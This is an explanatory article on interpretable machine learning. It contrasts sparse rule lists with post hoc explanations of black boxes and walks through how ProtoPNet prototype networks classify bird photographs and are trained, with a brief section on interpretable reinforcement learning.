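# Interpretable machine learning beyond sparse decision trees: prototype networks for images and interpretable reinforcement learning

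## From sparse trees to images and sequential decisions

Interpretable machine learning builds predictive models whose workings a person can follow. Its best-known models are short lists of rules, point scores that a doctor can add up from memory, and decision trees with a handful of branches. These small models suit tables of data in which every column means something by itself, such as a patient's age or a defendant's number of past offences. Photographs don't have such columns, and neither do long runs of decisions in which each choice changes the next situation. Researchers have tried to build interpretable models for both. For images, the main approach is the prototype network, which classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. For sequences of decisions, interpretable reinforcement learning produces decision rules in the form of trees, comparisons with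 stored examples, or statements about named objects.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field of use, that make it easier for people to understand. A model is inherently interpretable if its designers constrain its computation so that a person can follow it. Alternatively, designers can train a model without such constraints and use a separate method to explain its decisions, which is called post hoc explanation. The unconstrained model is a "black box", a term that also covers simple models whose owners keep them secret. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed.

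### A tree short enough to follow by hand

A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in predictions, and a sparse tree has few of them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS, which she helped to develop, learned it from records in Broward County, Florida. It has the form of a rule list, which is a tree with all its branches on one side:

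1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 30 with three prior offences is too old for the first two rules and one offence short of the third, so the model predicts no arrest. One more offence would reverse the prediction. A woman of 22 with the same record falls under the second rule, so the model predicts arrest. A reader can also see that the model leaves out factors such as the seriousness of the current charge, and can object to what it includes, such as the different treatment of men and women at 19.

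CORELS finds such a list by minimising the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to offset its penalty. The search is hard. Older methods such as CART, from 1984, choose one split at a time and never go back to repair a bad split. Rudin and colleagues compare two trees on a standard test problem called Monk 2. The CART tree has 16 leaves (end points) and classifies 69.4% of unseen cases correctly, while the tree from GOSDT, a newer optimising algorithm, has 9 leaves and classifies 73.2% correctly. In 2021 the optimising methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables in about ten minutes.

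In image data, each column of the table is a pixel's colour value. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a row of 150,528 numbers, and a tree might first test whether the red value at row 90, column 112 exceeds 140. Anyone could carry out that test as easily as the test on age, but they would learn nothing from it, because the same pixel might lie on a sparrow's wing in one photograph and on the branch behind it in the next. A small movement of the camera can change the result even though the bird stays the same. Rudin writes that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". The arrest rules were readable because their columns had meanings, and keeping the list short helped only because of that.

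### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, focuses her argument on high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She describes a post hoc explanation as a second model that approximates the original black box. If the explanation matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box, so the two must differ somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in about one case in ten, and its user cannot tell which cases those are.

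An explanation model can also match another model's predictions while computing them differently. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data. An explanation model that used race could reproduce most of these predictions but would misdescribe how the original model makes them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

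For images, the usual post hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered to a prediction. Rudin reproduces two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. Saliency maps show where the relevant pixels are, but not how the network used them.

Her remaining objections are practical. A judge who does not know what went into a score cannot sensibly adjust it for facts outside the database. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person, so if typists get 1% of entries wrong, roughly 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

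These arguments differ in scope. The argument about approximation still allows for an explanation that is partial but accurate in what it covers. The typing errors are a problem with long questionnaires, whatever model uses the answers. COMPAS is also a weak example, since Rudin herself notes that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company published it. The husky and flute example applies most directly to image networks, because they are hard to understand due to real complexity rather than secrecy.

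### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. How many black boxes this would rule out depends on how often such a model exists. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off, and holds that on tabular data with meaningful columns, the difference in performance is often insignificant. In her project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models helped the team find faults in the data and improve performance by far more.

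She also gives a reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist, which she calls the Rashomon set argument. Finite data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and if that set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives a credit-scoring example in which models with 27 to 36 variables performed the same on test data. By 2021 Rudin and her co-authors had gone further, writing that no scientific evidence supports a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they conceded that making a model very small almost always reduces accuracy.

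The most direct reply is theoretical. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on what a learner may choose. Let H be all the classifiers available and I the subset that people judge interpretable. The error of the classifier that the learner picks then has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

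Approximation error is the lowest error that any member of the set can reach. Estimation error is how far the chosen classifier falls short of that best member because the training data were limited. Since I lies inside H, its best member cannot beat the best of H, so restricting the choice to I leaves approximation error the same or raises it. Estimation error often shrinks, because a learner with fewer classifiers to choose from is less able to fit noise in the data. Its upper bound scales roughly as √(d/m), where d measures how flexible the set is and m is the number of training examples. With few examples, the drop in estimation error can offset any rise in approximation error and even raise accuracy. With very many, estimation error is close to zero for both sets, so any rise in approximation error lowers accuracy.

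On this analysis, Rudin's examples are cases in which the gap happens to be small. Dziugaite and colleagues also identify a computational obstacle. For some problems, a short logical formula fits the data perfectly, but no efficient algorithm can find it (under a standard assumption of complexity theory), while a longer, less readable equivalent is easy to learn. Their model holds the dataset fixed, whereas the New York project gained its accuracy by changing the data, so the two positions contradict each other less than their titles suggest.

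Recent evidence is mixed on whether interpretable models match black boxes in accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten kinds of model predicted which of 442,067 American survey respondents had ever had a heart attack. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An additive model, which sums one readable curve per variable plus some pairwise terms, scored 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best black box. Removing two columns that recorded consequences of heart disease lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

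Results from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that spans many tables, are less favourable to simple models. It rates methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and its tuned and combined linear models score 919 against 1,569 for the best neural network. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of comparisons, as *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains, so a lead of 650 means winning about 98%. Linear models are the simplest interpretable models, though, and a good additive model might lose less. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin. These results are consistent with Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable, but they contradict the broader claim that it never appears on tabular data.

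*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the final step of large pretrained networks for tables so that each prediction is a weighted average of the known answers for training cases. The modified networks were about as accurate as existing ones on 55 datasets. A reader can see which training cases counted and by how much, but the network that decides which cases are similar remains opaque. Prototype networks for images similarly combine a final step that can be inspected with an opaque network that judges similarity.

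### Ten challenges, and the one about images

The 2021 survey sets out ten open problems for the field:

1. optimising sparse logical models such as decision trees
2. optimising scoring systems
3. keeping additive models sparse and readable
4. modern case-based reasoning, including in neural networks
5. tying each neuron of a network to one concept that people have named in advance
6. doing the same when nobody has named the concepts
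7. reducing data to a few dimensions so that people can look at it
8. building in physical or causal constraints
9. describing the Rashomon set
10. interpretable reinforcement learning

Case-based reasoning, the fourth, solves a new problem using similar old ones. A program can compare a new case with every training case, or with a few learned representatives, called prototypes. Comparing whole cases often makes little sense. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a strawberry cheesecake recipe, which partly resembles a recipe for plain cheesecake and partly one for strawberry pancakes. This is why researchers are interested in comparing parts of cases, which for images requires a way to represent the parts so that they can be compared.

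A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. A filter is a block of weights, say three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. If every row of the filter has the weights −1, 0, 1, the sum is 0 over an even surface and 3 where the left column of pixels is black (value 0) and the right column is white (value 1), so this filter detects a vertical edge. Each filter's sums form a map. Further layers run filters over those maps and shrink them. Training sets all the weights.

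The result is a grid of, for instance, 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers in each. The backbone is the part of the network that produces this grid, and a latent patch is the vector in one cell. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a square of about 32 by 32 pixels, though its numbers also depend on the surroundings. An ordinary classifier blends the 49 latent patches and computes a score for each class. ProtoPNet, the 2019 network from Rudin's group that began this line of work, instead measures how close the latent patches are to stored prototypes.

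The survey describes three difficulties. First, video multiplies the amount of data to compare. Second, methods of the time gave experts little control over which prototypes a network learned. Third, bad prototypes were hard to fix. For example, a network trained on mammograms may learn text on the film as a prototype for cancer. Deleting that prototype can leave one class with fewer prototypes than the others, and there was no systematic way to replace it with a better one without retraining the whole network.

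### Decisions in sequence

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that makes the decisions) learns by trial and error. At each step it starts in a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In the survey's example of giving insulin to a diabetic patient, the state is the patient's measurements, the action is a dose, and the reward is positive when blood sugar is in the healthy range.

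The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The Q-value of an action in a state is the return to expect from taking that action and following the policy from then on.

A toy version of the insulin case shows why the distinction between reward and return matters. Each step earns 1 point if the patient's sugar is in the healthy range and −1 if it is outside, and each injection subtracts 1 point. The patient's sugar is healthy but rising, three steps remain, and γ is 0.9. The policy is to inject when sugar is rising or high and otherwise to wait. An injection always brings sugar back to a steady healthy level, where it stays. Waiting now lets it go high.

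| First action | Rewards at the three steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1, −2, 1 | 1 − 1.8 + 0.81 = 0.01 |
| Inject | 0, 1, 1 | 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 |

Waiting has the better immediate reward but a much worse Q-value. The policy is a tree with two leaves, as easy to read as the arrest rules, but it shows only what the agent will do. It does not show the reason to inject, which is that waiting would reduce the reward at the next step.

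Rudin and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of their tenth challenge to such delayed consequences and to the agent's need to gather its own data by exploring. They ask which constraints would yield a readable and accurate policy, and whether anyone could test that such a policy exists before searching for it. They also ask how to simplify the state when it consists of raw images or a vast range of values. In 2021, they knew of no general method that performed well and let people see the agent's intent in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network serves as the policy. Most work at the time explained networks after they had been trained.

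## How ProtoPNet classifies an image

ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) measures how closely parts of a photograph match stored parts of training photographs, and adds up the matches for each class. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018; final version 2019) modelled it on the way people justify difficult identifications. For example, a birdwatcher points to the head and the wing bars, and a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical tumours. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

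### From a photograph to a prediction

Chen and colleagues illustrate the network with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. They crop each photograph to a box around the bird, supplied with the dataset, and resize it to 224 by 224 pixels. The backbone turns each image into a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches. Most of the backbone comes from an existing image classifier, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Chen and colleagues add two layers whose filters cover a single cell, so the filters recombine the numbers within a cell without mixing in its neighbours. Depending on the version, each latent patch has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, all between 0 and 1.

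The next layer, the prototype layer, stores 10 prototypes for each species, 2,000 in total. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. During training, projection sets each prototype equal to a latent patch from a training photograph of its species, so a person can look at the part of the photograph it came from. The training labels give only the species and don't mark parts such as heads or wings, so a "head prototype" is called that only because its picture shows a head.

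The layer measures the distance between each prototype and each of the 49 latent patches, which makes 98,000 comparisons per photograph. The squared distance, d², is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Suppose latent patches had only three numbers, and one patch of the photograph was (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). Its squared distance from the prototype (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) would be 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. Its squared distance from the prototype (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) would be 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36.

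*Similarity or distance?*, a post on the forum of the programming library PyTorch, quotes the part of the released code that does this. The code expands the square:

d² = |z|² − 2(z·p) + |p|²

z is the latent patch, p is the prototype, z·p is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |z|² and |p|² are the sums of the squares of the numbers in each. For the first prototype, this gives 1.01 − 1.92 + 0.93 = 0.02 again. The middle term uses the same multiply-and-add operation as an ordinary convolutional filter. So the prototype layer works like a convolutional layer with 2,000 filters, except that each filter is a latent patch from a real photograph and its output measures distance.

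The network then converts each distance into a similarity score, which is higher when the distance is smaller. Each prototype now has a 7 by 7 map of scores, and the network keeps only the highest score in each map, a step called max pooling. For the sparrow photograph, a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.954 and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

Max pooling discards the location of the best match, so a head prototype can match a patch on the tail. A second good match does not raise the score. Some patch is always the closest, so a photograph in which the bird's head is hidden still gets a score for every head prototype, although probably a low one.

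In the last layer, each species has a weight for every prototype. The network multiplies the similarity scores by a species' weights and adds up the products to get that species' total. For the sparrow photograph, Chen and colleagues report totals of 27.895 for the clay-coloured sparrow and around 5 for each of four other species. A function called softmax turns the totals into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all 200 species.

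### The similarity formula

The conversion from distance to similarity uses this formula, with a natural logarithm:

similarity score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small positive number ε prevents division by zero when d² is 0. Suppose that ε is 0.0001. The two prototypes in the three-number example would then score log(1.02 / 0.0201) = 3.93 and log(1.36 / 0.3601) = 1.33. Other distances give these scores:

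| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Solving the formula for d² gives a squared distance of about 0.019 for the sparrow's head score of 3.954 and about 0.31 for its head score of 1.447. If each latent patch has 128 numbers, corresponding numbers typically differ by about 0.012 in the first case and 0.049 in the second.

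The score is always positive, so a poor match adds almost nothing to a species' total but cannot by itself lower it. The score also rises most steeply at short distances, so a few very close matches can outweigh many loose ones. Cutting the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2 to the score, while cutting it from 10 to 1 adds only 0.6.

The choice of ε mainly affects the highest scores. If ε were ten times smaller, an exact match would score 11.5 instead of 9.2, but a patch at a squared distance of 0.02 would still score 3.93. A score of 6.5 is therefore a smaller percentage of the score for an exact match when ε is smaller.

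Later networks have kept the same structure but changed the measure of similarity. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) defines a ProtoPNet as a backbone, a layer that finds the best match for each prototype, and a final layer that turns the matches into class probabilities. This definition allows any measure. The usual alternative is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The two prototypes in the three-number example would have cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.80.

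*This Looks Better than That* (2024) tested six backbones and found that models using cosine similarity tended to be more accurate than those using distance. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues, reports that an angle-based measure also makes the original ProtoPNet much less sensitive to training settings. The logarithmic formula is still in use, for example in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026).

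### The scoring sheet

Chen and colleagues present another prediction, for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, as a scoring sheet. Each row multiplies a prototype's similarity score by its weight to get its points. The paper prints three rows and the total for each of two species. Subtracting the three rows' points from a species' total gives the points from the remaining prototypes.

| Species | Prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
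|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | Third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| | Remaining prototypes | | | 15.807 |
| | Total | | | 32.736 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | First prototype | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | Second prototype | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | Third prototype | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| | Remaining prototypes | | | 9.924 |
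| | Total | | | 16.886 |

The weights in the printed rows are all close to 1, so the difference between the two species comes mostly from the similarity scores. With the same ε as before, the head score of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014, less than a tenth of that for the sparrow's head.

A reader can use the sheet to work out how much each match mattered. Without the head match, the red-bellied woodpecker would have 25.067 points, still well ahead. Without the head and wing matches, it would have 20.117 and still lead. Without the third match too, it would drop to 15.807, behind the red-cockaded woodpecker. The prediction therefore does not depend on any single match. This calculation only removes scores. Painting over the bird's head in the photograph would also change the backbone's output in other cells, and could change the other scores.

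The three printed rows account for only 52% of the red-bellied woodpecker's points. Fully explaining why the network scored this species above all the others would require the sheets for all 200 species, which contain 2,000 rows in total.

The totals are also easy to misread because softmax depends on the difference between them, not their ratio. The red-bellied woodpecker has about twice as many points as the red-cockaded woodpecker, but its 15.85-point lead means the network assigns it about 7.6 million times the probability.

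The sheet leaves out each species' weights for the 1,990 prototypes that belong to other species. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, these weights start at −0.5, and training pushes them towards zero to reduce reasoning of the form "this bird belongs to one species because it does not resemble another". Small negative weights can remain, although *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on networks of this kind, describes the last layer as having only positive weights. If the 1,990 weights averaged −0.001 and the similarity scores averaged 1, a species' total would fall by about 2 points. That would not change the woodpecker result, but it could change the result for an image where the top two totals are close.

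### From whole images to parts of photographs

ProtoPNet grew out of an earlier network from the same group, described in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017). The earlier network compared whole images with whole-image prototypes and was tested on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. An encoder compressed each image of 28 by 28 pixels into 40 numbers, and the network measured the squared distance between these numbers and each of 15 prototypes. A decoder learned to rebuild images from their 40 numbers, so it could also draw each prototype as a picture.

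Two terms in the training objective helped make these pictures realistic and varied. One pulled each prototype towards at least one training image, and the other pulled each training image towards at least one prototype. When Li and colleagues removed both terms in an experiment on computer-generated pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images.

The last layer of this network multiplied distances by weights, so its most important weights were negative. For example, the prototype that looked like a 0 had a weight of −25.66 for class 0. A squared distance of 2 from that prototype would lower an image's score for class 0 by about 51, while a distance near zero would barely lower it. The correct class usually had the highest score because the distances lowered its score the least.

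For one test image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes were the three that looked like 6s, and the network gave that class a probability of 99.99%. Another prototype looked like a 2 but had larger negative weights for the classes 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) than for the class 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues explain that this 2 would resemble a 7 without its tail and an 8 with its ends joined. A reader who saw only the picture would misjudge which classes the prototype affected most.

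The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. Li and colleagues wrote, modestly, that their network let people "partially trace the path of classification".

This design suits handwritten digits because they are small, centred and free of background. According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder failed to produce realistic prototype pictures when trained on natural photographs. Even a good decoder shows only approximately what the prototype contains. Comparing whole images is also a problem because a bird's wing may closely match a prototype while its pose and background do not, and a single distance mixes these together.

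ProtoPNet's prototypes are illustrated with crops of training photographs instead of images from a decoder. This is possible because projection ties each prototype to a latent patch of a training photograph. The crop is chosen using a heat map. Each prototype covers one cell of the grid instead of the whole image, so different parts of a bird can match different training photographs. ProtoPNet converts distances into similarity scores and gives them mostly positive weights. A class therefore wins by gaining points for resemblances, which is easier to follow than a system in which the class that loses the fewest points wins.

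### Comparison with an attention map

Attention maps, like saliency maps, highlight regions of an image. Chen and colleagues distinguish attention maps that usually highlight the whole object, such as class activation maps, from those that highlight parts such as the head or the wing. ProtoPNet also highlights parts, but it shows the training example that each part resembles and scores the resemblance.

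This helps when the evidence for two classes comes from the same region. Plain maps for "clay-coloured sparrow" and "Brewer's sparrow" could both highlight the bird's head and look as alike as Rudin's two maps of the dog. ProtoPNet's explanation would include a picture of each species' head, with scores of 3.954 and 1.447. A reader could see from these that the network scored the bird's head as closer to the first species' than to the second's, which the maps alone could not show.

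ProtoPNet uses its stored prototypes to compute its scores, so changing a prototype changes the scores and can change the prediction. Researchers could also attach examples to an ordinary network by finding the training patches that most strongly activate one of its filters. Chen and colleagues object that the network doesn't use these examples in its computation, so the explanation may not be faithful.

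Chen and colleagues also criticise how some attention models choose their regions. RA-CNN, for instance, uses a second neural network to choose the next region, and nothing explains its choices. ProtoPNet highlights a region because that region is close to a prototype. This is a better explanation than RA-CNN provides, but it doesn't explain why the region and the prototype are close, which depends on the numbers that the backbone produced.

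### Which steps a reader can check

A person can inspect some steps more fully than others. The counts below are for a version of ProtoPNet with 128 numbers in each latent patch.

| Step | Output for one photograph | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 49 latent patches, with 6,272 numbers in total | Very little, because the numbers have no stated meaning |
| Distances to prototypes | 98,000 distances | The arithmetic, but not what the numbers stand for |
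| Similarity scores and max pooling | 2,000 scores | The formula, and which patch matched which prototype |
| Weighted sums | 200 totals | Every weight, multiplication and addition |
| Softmax | 200 probabilities | The whole conversion |

Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why people regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable. Its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The first two follow from the network's structure, so they hold for every ProtoPNet. The third depends on what a particular network has learned, and their survey describes prototypes that show background or have no clear meaning to people.

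*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) sets out a stricter test, called simulatability. A user who has the input and the model's explanation should be able to reproduce the decision process and reach the same prediction. The arrest rules pass this test, but ProtoPNet passes it only from the similarity scores onwards. Anyone can add up the woodpecker's points from the scores and weights, but a person could not work out from the two pictures of heads alone that they should score 6.499.

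The scoring sheet accurately reports the calculations it shows, but readers cannot tell from it alone how the network arrived at the scores. One backbone might place two heads close together because of their colour, and another because of their texture. The two networks would produce identical scoring sheets if the distances and weights were the same.

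## Training the prototypes, and the cost in accuracy

ProtoPNet's comparisons work only if the backbone puts similar bird parts close together and the prototypes lie among them. Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages, which they can repeat. Gradient descent first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes, projection then ties each prototype to a training photograph, and a final step adjusts the weights on the scoring sheet.

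### Pulling patches together and pushing them apart

Gradient descent changes a network's numbers in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers a cost. The cost here has three terms:

cost = cross-entropy + λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep

Cross-entropy penalises wrong predictions, and ordinary classifiers usually train on it alone. For each training photograph, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct species. The penalty is 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 2.3 if it is 10%.

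The cluster cost (Clst) and the separation cost (Sep) are averages over the n training photographs:

Clst = (1/n) Σ min |z − p|², over prototypes p of the photograph's own species

Sep = −(1/n) Σ min |z − p|², over prototypes p of all other species

In both formulas, min is the smallest squared distance between any of the photograph's 49 latent patches, z, and any of those prototypes. Lowering Clst pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards at least one prototype of the right species. Sep has a minus sign, so lowering it pushes the photograph's patches away from the nearest prototype of a wrong species.

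The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. *This Looks Better than That* centres its search for good settings on magnitudes of 0.8 for the cluster term and 0.08 for the separation term. At those settings, reducing the distance to the right species' prototype lowers the loss ten times as much as increasing the distance to the wrong species' prototype by the same amount.

During this stage, Chen and colleagues hold the last layer fixed. Each species has a weight of 1 for its own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. If a patch of a sparrow image lies close to a woodpecker prototype, the sparrow's total falls and the woodpecker's rises. Because the weights cannot change, gradient descent can correct this only by moving the patch or the prototype.

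The separation cost also favors prototypes that show what distinguishes a species from others. If two species have the same wing bars, a wing-bar prototype for one will match photographs of the other, which raises the cost. The prototypes therefore tend to show distinctive features, and can leave out those that are typical of a species but also common in others.

### Projection and the limits of its guarantee

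Gradient descent can leave a prototype at a point that matches no actual photograph. Projection moves it to the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of its species. A species with 30 training photographs would have 1,470 candidate patches. The search takes about as much computation as a pass through an ordinary convolutional layer.

Moving a prototype changes its similarity scores and could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move little and the network was confident enough beforehand. With 10 prototypes per species, projection can lower the correct species' total by at most Δ, and raise any other species' total by at most Δ, where

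Δ = 10·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

The number δ lies between 0 and 1 and also determines how far the prototypes may move. If the top two totals are at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same.

Δ is always between 6.9 and 8.1, so the lead must be at least 13.9 points. At that lead, softmax gives the top species about a million times the probability of the runner-up. In practice the lead must be larger, because Δ approaches 6.9 only when δ approaches 0 or 1, where the theorem allows other species' prototypes almost no movement. The table gives the limits on movement as shares of the distance between the prototype and the photograph's nearest patch.

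| δ | Limit for the correct species' prototypes | Limit for other species' prototypes | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 13.9 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 10% | 15.4 |
| 0.44 | 20% | 20% | 16.2 |
| 0.8 | 34% | 9% | 15.4 |

The limit for other species' prototypes is slightly tighter, because the theorem subtracts a small constant from it. The most generous setting for them, 0.44, requires a lead of 16.2 points. The red-bellied woodpecker's lead of 15.85 points over the red-cockaded woodpecker would not be enough, although that lead comes from a finished network.

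The limit on how far the correct species' prototypes may move excludes many training photographs. If projection may move a prototype by at most 20% of its distance to a given photograph, the photograph's nearest patch must be at least five times as far from the prototype as the replacement patch is. The photograph that supplies the replacement patch can never meet this limit, because the prototype moves the whole distance to it.

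The theorem also assumes that every species gives zero weight to other species' prototypes, but at the first projection those weights are still −0.5. The proof can be adapted because the prototypes of every species other than the two being compared affect both totals equally, so they don't change the lead. The lead is then 1.5 times the difference between the two species' summed similarity scores, which raises the required lead from 16.2 to about 24.3 points.

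The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so a photograph that fails it may well keep its label. Projection therefore does not necessarily change most predictions. But *This Looks Better than That* notes that projection can reduce accuracy early in training, though the effect settles down later. For this reason, its training procedure records accuracy on held-out photographs just before and just after each projection, and stops only when neither figure has improved for three projections in a row.

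### Fitting the last layer

After projection, Chen and colleagues freeze the backbone and the prototypes and adjust only the last layer's weights, w. The cost is now

cost = cross-entropy + λ Σ |w|, summed over each species' weights for other species' prototypes

This problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point of the loss. That guarantee no longer holds when the backbone can also change.

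The penalty on absolute values, called an L1 penalty, pushes a weight towards zero equally hard whatever the weight's size, so it can remove the weight entirely. A penalty on squares would push less as the weight shrank. The L1 penalty therefore leaves each species' total depending almost entirely on its own ten prototypes. Chen and colleagues report that this step also improves accuracy. It does not change the prototypes or their pictures.

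### Prototype collapse

None of these loss terms rewards variety among a species' ten prototypes. Clst can reach zero with one good prototype per species, wherever the other nine lie. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of a species' ten prototypes had converged on nearly identical wing patterns. In its American goldfinch example, five of the ten fell on the background.

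Prototype collapse occurs when several prototypes end up representing the same feature. It makes a scoring sheet misleading even if every number on it is correct. With weights near 1, six prototypes of the same wing add the same evidence to the score six times, so a reader sees what look like six reasons when there is only one.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, blame neural collapse, a tendency of networks trained for a long time with cross-entropy to give all the examples of a class nearly the same features. If the features of all the image patches of a species drift towards one average vector, its prototypes do too. Jia and colleagues call this a "geometric inevitability", which overstates it. If the process ran to completion, a bird's head, its wing and the branch beneath it would all have the same features and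 would be indistinguishable in a heat map. Trained ProtoPNets do distinguish heads from wings, so the process must stop well before completion.

*Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025), a study of networks that learn from unlabelled images, attributes the collapse to training the backbone and the prototypes together with the same objective. It proposes updating the prototypes with a separate objective. In DINOv2, a widely used network of this kind, 98% of the prototypes for whole images had collapsed, but only 15.9% of those for local regions. The choice of objective therefore has a large effect on collapse, at least without labels.

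### Prototypes at right angles

Jia and colleagues prevent a species' prototypes from becoming the same vector by keeping them at right angles. Each species has ten prototypes, u₁ to u₁₀, which together satisfy two conditions:

uⱼ·uₖ = 0 for any two different prototypes, and uₖ·uₖ = 1 for each one

Vectors that meet these conditions are called orthonormal, and the set of all such groups of ten is a Stiefel manifold. The training procedure restores the right angles after each step of gradient descent, so the constraint always holds. Earlier methods instead added a penalty for similar prototypes, which the cross-entropy loss could outweigh.

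The similarity score also changes. A species' total is

total = Σ σₖ · max (uₖ·z)²

where max picks the photograph's best-matching patch, z, and σₖ is a weight that cannot be negative. An L1 penalty reduces unnecessary weights to exactly zero, so species can end up with different numbers of prototypes. Most CUB images use three.

Requiring a species' ten prototypes to be at right angles to each other doesn't determine which directions they take. If all the weights σₖ were equal, rotating the whole set would leave a patch's summed score unchanged, so cross-entropy would do little to favor a direction that responds to heads over one that responds to a mixture of head and wing. Jia and colleagues therefore add two penalties, one for heat maps that spread over many cells and one for heat maps that overlap. The formula also squares the product, so a patch that points in exactly the opposite direction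 to a prototype scores as highly as one that points the same way.

With a ResNet-50 backbone, this method classified 88.4% of cropped CUB test images correctly. Without the right-angle constraint it reached 85.2%, almost the same as the 85.1% of an ordinary ResNet-50, so the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

### OPAL's fixed prototypes

Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, go further and fix the prototypes before training begins. Each species gets five axes of its own in a space of 1,000 dimensions (200 species times five). Training changes only the network that maps photographs into this space. A prediction takes five steps:

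1. A layer of single-cell filters turns the backbone's output into 1,000 maps, one per axis.
2. At each cell, softmax converts the 1,000 values into shares that add up to 1, so the axes compete for the cell.
3. Max pooling keeps the highest share in each map.
4. The network scales the resulting list of 1,000 numbers to length 1.
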